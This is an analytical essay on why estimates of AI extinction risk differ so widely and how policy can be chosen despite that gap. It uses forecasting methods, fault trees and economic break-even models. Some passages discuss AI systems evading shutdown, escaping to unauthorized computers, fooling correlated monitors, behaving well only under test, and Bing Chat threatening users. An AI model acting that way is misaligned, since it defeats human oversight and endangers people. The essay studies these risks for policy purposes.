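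The formula limits how low a skeptic's estimate of extinction risk from AI can go. Suppose a skeptic thinks the concerned person's 25% is about right if their own reasons for optimism are wrong. To estimate 0.1% overall, the skeptic must put the chance of being wrong below 0.4%, since 0.4% of 25% is 0.1%. An 8% chance of being wrong would put their estimate at 2% or more. But the skeptic might reply that the risk would be only 1% even if their main argument failed, in which case a 10% chance of failure is compatible with an estimate of 0.1%. The formula can't settle that disagreement, but it turns a vague argument about overconfidence into two questions the skeptic can answer, namely how likely their main argument is to fail and how high the risk would be if it did.

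Independent reasons to expect safety can lower the floor on a skeptic's estimate. If a skeptic has two such reasons, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, both will be wrong only once in 400 times. If the risk of extinction is 25% in that case, it adds about 0.06 percentage points to the estimate. Research that gave people a second, unrelated reason to expect safety could therefore justify a very low estimate, which more evidence for the first reason could not. But the two reasons would have to be independent. "Developers will learn to control AI" and "governments will stop it if they don't" are not, because both become less plausible if AI improves too fast for anyone to react.

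### Asking better questions about small risks

Improving how researchers ask for small probabilities would be the cheapest and fastest project. The format of a question can change people's answers about AI by nearly six orders of magnitude, so some of the reported gap may come from how people express their opinions.

Surveys could help people think about small probabilities by restating them as frequencies. Feynman wrote that a risk of 1 in 100,000 per flight would mean NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one, a claim few engineers would have defended. A survey could tell someone who gives AI extinction a 0.001% chance that, if 100,000 civilizations faced the same situation, they would expect only one to be destroyed. It could also ask how likely their main argument is to be wrong and how high the risk would be if it were, then show them what these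 answers imply. Researchers could randomly assign people to different question formats, then test which formats give stable answers a month later and which give the most accurate answers about rare events with known frequencies.

This would take months, so the results could arrive before most of the important decisions about AI. But it would mainly affect the lowest estimates, so it would do little to resolve the disagreement among the AI experts in the 2022 tournament, most of whom gave much larger numbers. It might even widen the measured gap, if some people who now write 1% turn out to mean one in a million.

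### Agreeing in advance on what would change an estimate

A conditional tree is meant to keep people from deciding what evidence means only after they have seen it, as NASA's officials did with seal erosion. Participants choose an event that could happen within a few years, then write down how likely it is and what their estimate of extinction risk will be if it happens and if it doesn't. Each outcome can branch into later events. The Forecasting Research Institute has used such trees to look for informative questions about AI.

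Suppose the event is that, by the end of 2029, an AI system keeps itself running for a month on computers it was never given, while people try to shut it down. The skeptic and the concerned person might write:

| | Skeptic | Concerned person | Ratio of extinction estimates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction risk now | 0.1% | 25% | 250 |
| Probability of the event | 2% | 80% | |
| Extinction risk if it happens | 2% | 30% | 15 |
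| Extinction risk if it doesn't | 0.06% | 5% | about 80 |

Each person's current estimate has to equal the average of their two possible future estimates, weighted by how likely each one is. For the concerned person, 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% = 25%.

Here the gap shrinks whatever happens, because each person confidently expects a different result and whoever is wrong has to change their estimate a lot. This depends on the choice of event. If the concerned person had given the event only a 40% chance, and would put the risk of extinction at 40% if it happened, they would still put the risk at 15% if it didn't. The two estimates would then differ by a factor of about 245, almost as much as now. Good questions are therefore about near-term events on which the two sides strongly disagree, but many skeptics and concerned people may not disagree strongly about anything that will happen before 2030.

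Participants could complete a tree within weeks, but they would have to wait for events to answer its questions. A question that resolves in 2029 is too late for decisions about systems companies are building now. Questions that resolve within six months would help sooner, but they usually concern smaller events that justify smaller changes to the estimates. Trees also can't force anyone to keep their word, but they do make it obvious when someone doesn't, an advantage NASA's engineers didn't have.

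### Experiments designed by both sides

Skeptics and people concerned about extinction could also produce evidence together. The most valuable question to study would be whether people would contain AI failures before losing control. The UK AI Security Institute's test network, Zero Energy, had no defenders, so the obvious next experiment is to add some.

Before testing, both sides would agree on the network, the defenders' staff and budget, and what counts as regaining control. They would also write down how often they expect the defenders to succeed against several generations of models. Suppose the skeptic predicts 95% and the concerned person predicts 50%. If the defenders won 19 of 20 independent runs, that result would be nearly 20,000 times as likely under the skeptic's prediction as under the concerned person's, so a few weeks of testing could settle that disagreement almost completely.

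However, it would settle only a disagreement about one network. The concerned person could accept the result and still expect defenders to lose to a more capable model, or expect governments to respond more slowly than a security team. Testing older and newer models side by side would help with the first objection by showing whether defenders become less successful as models improve. For the second, researchers would need exercises in which officials and companies from several countries must agree on a shutdown with incomplete information. These exercises would be less realistic, and a model might behave differently if it recognized the test.

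The institute took five months to build Zero Energy, so a version with defenders could plausibly produce results within a year, soon enough to influence decisions about how to secure and monitor AI systems. The results would go out of date quickly, so researchers would have to repeat the test with each new generation of models. Before each round, both sides should write down their predictions for the test and how the result would change their estimates of the risk of extinction. Otherwise they could agree about the defenders and still disagree about the risk of extinction.

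### Counting incidents and near misses

AI companies and government institutes have disclosed many incidents, but a count such as 19 unauthorized actions is hard to interpret alone, because it would be alarming in a hundred runs and perhaps reassuring in ten million. A useful count needs a fixed definition of an incident and a record of how much the agents were used. Feynman had both for the Shuttle's main engines, which had about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of operation, 13 of them in the first half. He could see that engineers were fixing problems, but he still estimated that at least one more surprise was likely in the next 250,000 seconds.

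A similar record for AI would test the skeptics' claim that people learn from small failures. Benjamin and colleagues found that the chance of losing a new launch vehicle typically halved after about 40 flights, because engineers removed each cause of failure as soon as they found it. Some of that learning carried over to new designs. The American Thor rocket failed in five of its first ten launches, but its successor, Delta, started much safer because engineers had replaced the parts that proved unreliable. If the rate of serious AI incidents fell within each generation of models and each new generation started lower, that would be good evidence for the skeptics' claim. If the rate jumped with each more capable model, that would favor the concerned.

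Near misses can also help researchers estimate the rate of disasters that have not happened. If a fire disables half of a reactor's safety systems, engineers can calculate the chance that the rest would have failed too. A hundred such fires, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a meltdown, would cause about 0.1 meltdowns on average. For AI, counting near misses would be easier than estimating the chance that each one leads to disaster. Suppose AI systems escaped 200 times a year. If each escape had a 1 in 10,000 chance of growing beyond human control, the risk would be about 2% a year, but if the chance were 1 in 10 million, the risk would be 0.002%. Researchers can't tell from today's incidents which chance is right.

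Governments could require reports immediately, but establishing a trend would probably take a year or two. This is soon enough to inform rules about monitoring and access, and the count would keep improving as companies used more agents. It would narrow disagreement about how often AI systems exceed their limits and whether companies correct them, but it would barely narrow disagreement about the chance of a final, uncorrected failure.

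### Fault trees for AI

Since 2025, several groups have been adapting probabilistic risk assessment, the family of methods that includes fault trees, to AI. Analysts often have to ask experts how likely a step is, so the estimates depend on the same judgments that people were already arguing about. Rasmussen's team had this problem to a much smaller degree, because nuclear engineers could look up how often a pump fails.

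Backups are also hard to analyze because they can fail together. Suppose three AI monitors watch an agent, and each misses 1% of dangerous actions. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same dangerous action one time in a million. If they are copies of the same model and share a blind spot that covers 0.5% of dangerous actions, all three miss at least 1 in 200. An analyst who assumed independence would be wrong by a factor of at least 5,000, for much the same reason that General Electric's figure was not credible.

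Even good fault trees leave out dangers nobody has thought of. Lewis and colleagues wrote that a complete tree is impossible in principle, so analysts can only hope to show that what they omitted is small, and often it isn't. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the Shuttle's actual risk before its 25th flight was about five times what a detailed assessment would have given, and that early Soviet launch vehicles in the Soyuz family were about ten times as risky as their known problems implied. Chernobyl resulted from human errors that existing analyses did not cover. An assessment of AI would have to allow for at least as much omitted risk, and that allowance alone could take up most of the tenfold range.

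Fault trees are much better at showing which problems matter most than at estimating the overall risk. Lewis and colleagues advised regulators to avoid calculating absolute risks without adequate data, but to keep using the method to map how accidents could develop, while openly stating the limits of their knowledge. A fault tree for AI could show, for example, that nearly every route to disaster involves an agent obtaining computing power its developer doesn't control. People who put the overall risk at 0.1% and 25% could both accept that finding and agree that companies should first guard against agents obtaining computing power this way.

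A partial map of this kind might take months, but a full study would take far longer. Rasmussen's took three years and nearly 60 experts. If the length of task that the best AI models can complete kept doubling every four months, as it has recently, it would grow about 500-fold in three years, so the finished study would describe systems that nobody used anymore.

Even if the research is finished in time, people might not act on the results. The Reactor Safety Study found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error were important sources of risk. In September 1978, Lewis and colleagues complained that regulators' research and rules still didn't reflect this. In January 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew any endorsement of the study's executive summary. Two months later, a stuck valve and a series of operator mistakes caused part of the reactor core at Three Mile Island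 to melt.

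## When does a tenfold difference in risk change the best policy?

Even the most promising research would probably leave many people's estimates of extinction risk more than a factor of ten apart. Whether that gap matters depends on the policy. A cheap precaution can be worth its cost whether the risk is 0.1% or 25%, while an expensive one may be worth it only if the risk is 25%.

### The risk at which a policy pays for itself

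A policy's break-even probability is the level of risk at which its expected benefit equals its cost:

break-even probability = cost / (share of the risk the policy removes × value of what it saves)

If a human life is worth $2 million, 8 billion lives are worth $16 quadrillion. A policy that removes a tenth of the risk of extinction, whatever that risk is, would be worth $1.6 quadrillion if extinction were otherwise certain. A safety program that did this for $100 billion would break even at a risk of about 0.006%, or one in 16,000. A halt to AI development that removed the same tenth of the risk but cost the world $50 trillion would break even at about 3%. All these inputs are illustrative.

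| Estimate of extinction risk | Expected benefit | $100 billion program | $50 trillion halt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001% | $16 billion | Oppose | Oppose |
| 0.1% | $1.6 trillion | Favor | Oppose |
| 1% | $16 trillion | Favor | Oppose |
| 10% | $160 trillion | Favor | Favor |
| 25% | $400 trillion | Favor | Favor |

The skeptic at 0.1% and the concerned person at 25% both favor the program, although their estimates differ by a factor of 250. They disagree about the halt. Two estimates lead to different choices about a policy only if its break-even probability lies between them. For example, someone at 1% is a factor of ten away from both 0.1% and 10%, but agrees with a person at 0.1% about both policies and disagrees with a person at 10% about the halt.

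People who put the risk at 3% and 3.3% would also disagree about the halt, but their disagreement would matter little. At 3%, the halt costs $50 trillion and has an expected benefit of $48 trillion, so adopting it would be only a slight mistake.

Changing the other inputs can move the break-even point by as much as people's risk estimates differ. If the halt removed half of the risk instead of a tenth, it would break even at a risk of 0.6%. Valuing a life at about $10 million, as US agencies do, would also put the break-even point at 0.6%. At $200,000 per life, the halt would break even at 31%, and even the concerned person would oppose it.

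The cost of a halt should also include whatever good AI would have done. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that about 170,000 people die every day and argues that sufficiently advanced AI could cure the diseases and aging behind most of these deaths. If each death is valued at $2 million, a year of deaths comes to $124 trillion. If the halt delayed the end of all these deaths by one year, its break-even point would rise from 3% to about 11%.

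Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI development to increase the risk. If they are right, the halt has no break-even point, and a higher estimate of the danger is a stronger reason to oppose it. Two people could therefore agree that the risk of extinction is 25% and want opposite policies.

### How much to spend

A government can usually choose how much to spend on safety, so two people who both favor spending something may still disagree about the amount. Jones (2025), an economist at Stanford, models this choice in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* He assumes that people will develop AI and that there is a single risk of extinction about ten years from now. In his baseline case, half of the risk cannot be removed at any price, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the rest. He values a life at $10 million and gives no weight to future generations.

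| Extinction risk without any spending | Best share of GDP to spend each year |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.5% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 15.8% |
| 2% | 23.2% |
| 10% | about 40% |
| 25% | about 48% |

Jones reports the results for risks up to 2%, and the last two rows come from solving his equation for higher risks. By the same equation, spending is worthwhile only above a risk of about 0.24%. A tenfold increase in risk from 0.1% to 1% therefore raises the best level of spending from nothing to almost a sixth of the economy. An increase from 10% to 25% changes the best level much less, because each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before and leaves people with less to live on.

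These surprisingly high shares follow from ordinary safety policy. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000, which is more than the average American produces in a year. Jones also points out that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%. He acknowledges that nobody knows whether that was the right amount.

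The skeptic should spend nothing in Jones's model but favored the $100 billion program in the earlier example because the two make different assumptions about how much risk the money removes. The earlier example assumed that $100 billion would remove 10% of the risk. World output is a little over $100 trillion a year, so under Jones's assumption the same sum would remove only about 0.03%. The program's break-even probability would then be about 2%, and the skeptic and the concerned person would disagree about the supposedly cheap policy too.

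Nobody has measured how much each dollar spent reduces extinction risk. At a 1% risk, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP under Jones's assumptions, but it falls to zero if spending is a fifth as effective as Jones assumes. If a life is worth $5 million, the best amount falls to 8.3%, as it would if the risk were halved. Counting one future generation the same size as today's population raises it to 29.5%.

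To allow for this uncertainty, Jones ran the model with 10 million random combinations of inputs, including extinction risks between 0% and 2%. The best amount to spend was at least 1% of GDP in about two thirds of the runs and zero in a third. He concludes that we are very likely spending too little. But the one-third figure depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs, and he had little evidence for them, especially for effectiveness.

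### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Jones (2023) asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* whether people should use advanced AI at all. He supposes that it raises consumption by 10% a year and that each year of use carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. He says he made up the 1% figure.

Standard American figures imply that a year of life is worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. A 1% chance of losing a year of life is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so people should use the AI. At a 2% risk, the loss is 12% and they should stop at once. The break-even risk is 10% divided by six, or about 1.7% a year, so two people whose estimates differ only twofold could reach opposite conclusions.

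How long people should keep using the AI depends on risk aversion, which in these models measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. At a risk aversion of 1, every doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount. Above 1, each doubling improves life less than the last, and there is a limit to how good consumption can make life.

| Risk aversion | Years of use at a 1% yearly risk | Consumption at the end, relative to today | Total risk of extinction |
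| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

With a risk aversion of 2, Jones's numbers imply that infinite wealth would make a year of life only a sixth better than it is now. A one-time gamble for infinite wealth would therefore not be worth taking if the chance of extinction were above one in seven.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, get results that favor much more caution. In their model, a planner chooses between two futures on humanity's behalf. In the first, AI doesn't take over economic decisions, consumption grows by 1.75% a year, and AI poses no risk of extinction. In the second, AI does take over these decisions, and consumption grows by 30% a year if the AI shares human goals, but everyone dies immediately if it doesn't. The planner discounts the future by 3% a year, so a benefit next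 year counts for about 3% less than the same benefit now.

The highest risk this planner would tolerate is 45% at a risk aversion of 1, but only 0.28% at 1.5, the value Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, and about 0.001% at 2. The first figure is about 40,000 times the last, a much larger gap than the one between the skeptic and the concerned person. The other assumptions matter less. At a risk aversion of 1, assuming AI-driven growth of 5% instead of 30% lowers the tolerable risk from 45% to 9%, and assuming a discount rate of 5% instead of 3% lowers it to 34%.

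Much of the apparent effect of risk aversion comes from an assumption about how good life already is. Growiec and Prettner treat life as having no value at a minimum level of consumption, and their results fit a world in which people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. With a risk aversion of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years' consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. The value of life is then already so close to its maximum that further growth hardly raises it. The last column below shows the results of their calculation using Jones's value of a year of life. Neither paper contains this comparison.

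| Risk aversion | Highest tolerable risk in Growiec and Prettner's model | The same with a year of life worth six years' consumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

With a conventional value of life, changing risk aversion from 1 to 2 changes the answer about sevenfold, rather than 40,000-fold. Someone who puts the risk at 5% would reject AI on Growiec and Prettner's preferred figures but accept it on any of those in the last column. So two people who agree about the risk could disagree about whether to accept AI because one expects extra wealth to improve life much more than the other does.

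Both models also simplify the alternative to AI. In Jones's simple version, consumption doesn't grow at all without AI. Houlden (2024) extends the model in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* to include other sources of growth, and finds a weaker case for accepting high risks because people give up less by doing without AI.

Jones adds that poor people have more to gain from growth and should be more willing to take risks for it. A single global policy can't suit both them and people who are already comfortable. Growiec and Prettner worry that the decision will in practice fall to a few political leaders and company heads who are unusually willing to take risks.

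### Longer lives and people not yet born

Jones finds that much larger risks of extinction can be worth taking if AI might save lives as well as raise incomes. Lives saved are measured in the same units as lives lost, so their value doesn't shrink as people get richer, as the value of extra wealth does.

Bostrom takes this idea furthest. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that successful superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it raises life expectancy if (1 − risk) × 1,400 is more than 40, meaning the risk is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the risk would have to be below 33%.

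The 97% limit is based on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. With a discount rate of 3%, the same figures give a limit of about 44%. Bostrom also deliberately counts only people who are already alive. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that a complete answer would have to include other important factors, and says he originally planned a second analysis aimed at minimizing existential risk.

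That second analysis could easily favor the opposite policy. Counting people who might live in later centuries as much as people alive now makes extinction a vastly greater loss but makes a delay of a few decades only slightly worse, since later generations could still benefit from AI. Two people who both put the risk at 10% could therefore disagree completely, with one wanting to launch immediately to save people who are now dying and the other wanting to wait for as long as waiting makes AI safer.

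Discounting can largely remove those later generations from the calculation. In another of Growiec and Prettner's cases, AI brings rapid growth but is certain to kill everyone at a known date. With a 3% discount rate and a risk aversion of 1.5, the planner accepts this if the date is at least 196 years away. A year of human life that far in the future counts for about 0.3% as much as a year now. At a discount rate of 0.2%, the date has to be more than 3,500 years away.

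### Does any risk justify any cost?

If a thousand future generations, each as large as today's population, count equally with people alive now, the $50 trillion halt breaks even at a probability of about 0.003%, and the skeptic should support it. Someone who counts everyone who might ever live can make the break-even probability as close to zero as they like, so that any risk above zero would justify any cost.

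In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is rational because even a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. Philosophers have long replied that a different god might punish believers, and that a tiny chance of infinite punishment matters just as much. Similarly, halting AI development might remove a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction from AI, but it might also stop someone from building the AI that would have prevented an extinction-level pandemic. If the second effect is even slightly larger, the enormous value of the future becomes an enormous reason not to halt. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities well enough to know which effect is larger.

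A second objection is political. Shulman and Thornley point out in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that this argument would require governments to reduce existential risk even if that demanded extreme sacrifices from people alive today, so democratic governments can't use it to guide policy. They also think governments don't need it, because standard cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

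Neither objection applies to the $100 billion program, which is worthwhile if the risk is above one in 16,000, even counting only people alive today. Narayanan and Kapoor raise a separate concern. With billions of lives at risk, they write, even a 1% estimate seems to justify drastic measures, including stopping AI development, so governments should first demand good evidence for the estimate. This is a strong argument against the halt, which is worthwhile at 10% but not at 1%. It is a weaker argument against the program, because anyone who rejects the program only because they think the risk is too low must believe it is below one in 16,000, and an estimate that low also needs evidence.

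### Can governments ignore small risks?

One could argue for treating any probability below some threshold, such as one in 10,000, as zero. People ignore tiny risks all the time, and a government that investigated every one-in-a-billion danger would have no time for anything else.

But anyone can divide a large risk into small ones that each fall below this threshold. A constant risk of 0.005% a year is below it every year, but adds up to about 0.5% over a century. Similarly, if a hundred companies each released a model with a 0.005% chance of causing extinction, a regulator who considered each release separately would ignore all of them, though the total risk would again be about 0.5%. The regulator could add up the risks first, but would then need a separate rule for which risks to count together.

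Governments don't need such a threshold to avoid wasting money. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at one in a million would value cutting that risk by a tenth at $1.6 billion, and so would oppose the $100 billion program without treating the risk as zero. They should still support an equally effective program that cost $1 billion.

Very small estimates are also unreliable because the argument behind them may be wrong. That is a reason to revise them, often upwards, before comparing them with the break-even point.

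### When to wait for better estimates

Research before a decision has value only if it could change the decision. Suppose officials think the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 25%. The $100 billion program is worthwhile at either level of risk, so they gain nothing by waiting to find out which figure is right.

The halt is worthwhile only if the risk is 25%. Their average estimate is about 12.6%, so if they have to decide now, they should choose the halt, which has an expected net benefit of about $151 trillion. If research could first reveal the true risk, they would halt only when it was 25%, gaining $350 trillion half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of $175 trillion. The research is therefore worth up to $24 trillion, mostly because it might let them avoid an unnecessary halt.

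Real research is unlikely to be so conclusive. A reassuring result would change these officials' minds only if it were at least seven times as likely when the risk is 0.1% as when it is 25%. A single weaker result would leave them in favor of the halt, so it would not be worth delaying the halt to get one.

A halt could also become impossible while the officials wait, because a developer publishes a model's files and thousands of people copy them, or because an AI system escapes to computers that nobody can find. If the chance of this happening during the research is more than 14%, the officials should halt now, even if the research is certain to give the right answer.

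Delaying AI itself is often easier to reverse, since people who postpone a launch can still launch later. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showed that adopting a transformative technology later can be best if its harms are irreversible. But people who die during the delay can't benefit from a later launch. In Bostrom's model, about one person in 40 dies each year, so waiting another year is worthwhile for people alive today only if it raises the chance of a safe launch by about one-fortieth of its current value. Someone who puts the risk at 25% should wait if a year of safety research would bring it below about 23%. Someone who puts it at 0.1% should not wait, because even removing the whole risk would save fewer people than would die during the delay.

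When waiting is worthwhile in this model, the best delay is usually less than ten years. It is longest when safety research moves at a moderate speed, because very fast research soon makes further waiting unnecessary and very slow research makes waiting nearly pointless. Discounting the future generally lengthens the best delay, because it reduces the value of the centuries of life that a launch might bring. For someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term survival, the drawback of waiting is the chance that something else destroys humanity first, rather than the number of people who die each year, and this drawback is presumably much smaller.

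Bostrom concludes that, for many combinations of assumptions, developers should move quickly until they can build superintelligence and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. A pause at that point would let researchers study the actual system instead of guessing from weaker ones. But he warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. A late pause also requires developers to recognize the right moment, keep the system contained while they study it, and trust that no competitor will deploy a similar one first.

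## Can governments choose AI policy while the estimates stay far apart?

Officials have to decide whether to license AI developers, inspect them or leave them alone, even if they don't know whether the risk of extinction from AI is 0.1% or 25%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science written for policymakers by more than 100 independent experts, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but researchers need time to learn how it affects society. Officials may impose rules that fail or do harm if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to the danger if they wait for conclusive evidence.

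### Does a policy need a number?

Narayanan and Kapoor think officials can make policy without an agreed estimate of the risk by choosing measures that make sense under many estimates. *AI as Normal Technology* calls some measures "no regret" because they would be useful whatever happens with AI. Examples include protecting the free press, bringing technical experts into government, shielding whistleblowers and setting up early warning systems.

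They also favor some measures that don't meet this standard, such as encouraging developers to release models openly. Wider access would help people defend themselves against ordinary misuse of AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course, but changing course may be impossible with open releases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the files.

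People who want to halt AI development have a different objection to relying on no-regret measures, which is that a measure can help at every level of risk and still be far too weak. If the risk of extinction is 25% and the measures everyone can accept remove a tenth of it, a 22.5% risk remains. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that compromise can work on the hardest question, whether to restrict powerful AI to a few organizations or make it widely available. Restricting it might contain a superintelligence, but would also concentrate power in those organizations. Making it widely available has the opposite effects, and a government can't fully do both.

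Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute wants explicit numbers. Like Hickman, he thinks people in policy debates already rely on unstated ones. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he compares extinction risk with inflation, for which American researchers have collected professional forecasts since the 1960s. With a published estimate, an official could say "I am much less worried than these people" and explain why. Karger doesn't claim that everyone must first agree on the estimate. He concedes that policymakers can hardly act on an unexplained number from strangers recruited online, and that they will find it easier to rely on analysts who describe the mechanisms behind a decision. Narayanan and Kapoor ask for much the same explanation, so their remaining disagreement with Karger is about whether the number adds anything to it.

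Others would make developers show that their systems are safe before releasing them, as drug companies must do with new medicines. Officials would then not need to estimate the risk of extinction, but they would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable and what evidence would show that a system meets that limit. AI developers can't run the equivalent of a drug trial to test whether a system would overpower humanity, so a strict enough standard of proof would amount to a halt. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make the people who want restrictions prove the danger. Those people couldn't meet a strict standard either, so developers would carry on as before.

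Better research may not bring the estimates closer together. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of properties that could help an AI system escape human control, such as deception and self-preservation. They asked whether each study measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would carry over to real use. No study did well on the last question. The reviewers suspect that researchers can't responsibly do much better for the most dangerous properties, because a fully realistic test would itself be dangerous. As long as that remains true, the side that bears a strict burden of proof will usually lose, so choosing who bears it is nearly the same as choosing the policy.

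### Acting on a range of estimates

Analysts have developed methods for decisions in which nobody trusts the probabilities. One is robust decision making, which researchers at RAND developed. The usual approach is to agree on a forecast and then find the policy that does best if the forecast is right. In robust decision making, analysts start with a policy and look for the circumstances in which it fails:

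1. They simulate the policy under thousands of combinations of assumptions.
2. They find out what the failures have in common.
3. They change the policy to deal with those failures, and test it again.

Suppose a government plans to make developers register any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Analysts test the plan under different assumptions about the risk of extinction, the cost of inspections and the price of training. They might find that the plan works acceptably whether the risk is 0.1% or 25%, but fails whenever training becomes ten times cheaper, because small developers can then build dangerous models without reaching the threshold. The government could respond by letting the regulator lower the threshold over time. People who disagree about the risk of extinction could agree to this change, because the weakness it addresses comes from the price of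 training.

This method is good at improving policies but less good at choosing between them. A policy that does well in 95% of the simulations may be a poor choice if everyone dies in the other 5%. Deciding how much those simulations should count requires an estimate of how likely they are, which the method was supposed to avoid needing.

Another method is to minimize the largest possible regret. Regret here means how much worse a policy turns out than the best available alternative would have been. Take the earlier examples of a $100 billion safety program that removes a tenth of the extinction risk and a $50 trillion halt, but suppose that the halt removes half of the risk. The table shows the regret for each choice, in trillions of dollars:

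| | If the risk is 0.1% | If the risk is 1% | If the risk is 25% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 1.5 | 30 | 1,950 |
| Safety program | 0 | 14 | 1,550 |
| Halt | 43.5 | 0 | 0 |

If officials think only 0.1% and 1% are possible, they should choose the program, because its largest regret is $14 trillion, compared with $43.5 trillion for the halt. If they also think 25% is possible, the program's largest regret rises to $1,550 trillion and they should choose the halt. With these figures, the choice switches once the highest estimate they consider possible passes about 1.5%.

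So officials must still decide which estimates are possible, even though they don't need to say how likely each one is, and the highest estimate nearly determines the choice. Someone who wants a halt only has to get 25% onto the list. An opponent can respond by adding the possibility that a halt backfires. If a halt might raise a 25% risk by half, perhaps because less careful developers would continue in secret, its largest regret would be about $2,450 trillion and the program would again be the better choice. The method provides no way to reject far-fetched possibilities, so people who disagree about the risk would probably also disagree about the list.

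### Agreeing now on what to do later

Skeptics and people concerned about extinction may find it easier to agree on what would justify a restriction than on whether to impose one today. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, describes "tripwires", in which experts, companies and governments commit in advance to restrictions that apply only if a model turns out to have a dangerous ability. For example, if a model could give terrorists dangerous advice, its developer could release it only after making sure that even a determined person couldn't get that advice from it.

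Answers from the institute's 2023 project suggest how such a commitment could appeal to both sides. According to Karger, the skeptics gave only about a 1% chance that a group such as METR would find by 2030 that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. But if it did, they would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. The $50 trillion halt in the regret example is worthwhile if the risk is above about 0.6%, so the skeptics should oppose it today but support it after such a finding. Committing now to a conditional halt would cost them about $500 billion in expectation (a 1% chance of paying $50 trillion), and they would pay only if they too thought the halt was worthwhile. The concerned group would rather halt immediately, but should still prefer a conditional halt to none.

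This trigger might come too late. Once models can copy themselves and evade shutdown, a halt on development may not stop the copies. An earlier trigger would leave more time to respond, but it would be weaker evidence of danger, so the skeptics might not accept it.

People also have to agree on whether the condition has been met. Situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in, would be an obvious trigger because a model that has it could behave well only during tests. Uuk and colleagues rated it "weakly implausible" in the models they assessed, which dated from mid-2025 or earlier. The best study they found was evidence against it, and in the others a model might have seemed to know about itself only because it had memorized training text. The rating became "highly implausible" with stricter scoring and could have become "weakly plausible" with more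 generous scoring. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. The two reviews didn't measure quite the same thing, but a law that simply named situational awareness as its trigger could lead to years of argument over whether it applied.

A trigger can also apply by default unless tests rule out a dangerous ability, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. Something like this happened in 2025, when several developers released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. They didn't need to agree on the probability of disaster. But a halt demands much more than extra safeguards, and a developer or government may abandon a commitment when it becomes hard to keep.

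Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, proposed extending this approach to AI policy in general. They wanted researchers and officials to write a blueprint that matches possible conditions, such as a specific AI ability or a demonstrated harm, to suitable responses. People could then make progress on what to do without first agreeing on how likely each condition is. Their paper also started an argument about how much evidence governments should have before they act.

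### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, was deciding whether to sign SB 1047. The bill would have barred developers from releasing any of the largest models that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similarly serious harm. Bommasani and 16 colleagues, including Narayanan, published their statement that month. They argued that any "highly committal policy" should rest on strong evidence about the risks it addresses, since a major law passed without a clear understanding of those risks might do more harm than good. Newsom vetoed the bill a few days later and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science".

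Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that governments which insist on evidence before acting may never get it, because AI companies control much of what outsiders can learn. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the decisions that had led to it. Casper and colleagues add that researchers study what is easy to measure, and that many of them work for the industry or take its money. Five of the statement's 17 authors, they point out, had commercial affiliations that it didn't list. (A note added later acknowledged that several authors had unlisted affiliations.)

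They also compare calls for evidence-based AI policy with the tobacco industry's efforts to delay regulation. S. J. Green, who helped run one company's campaign and later regretted it, wrote that demanding scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay". The comparison is a good reason to ask who benefits from a delay, but it doesn't show that the people asking for evidence about AI are wrong. By the mid-1960s, scientists had found that smokers died of lung cancer far more often than nonsmokers, while nobody has comparable evidence about extinction from AI.

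Casper and colleagues make a more useful distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, and process regulation, which governs how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a rule that manufacturers must print nutrition facts on the label is about process. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but they think it is a reason to introduce a labeling rule sooner, because the rule helps people find out what they don't know.

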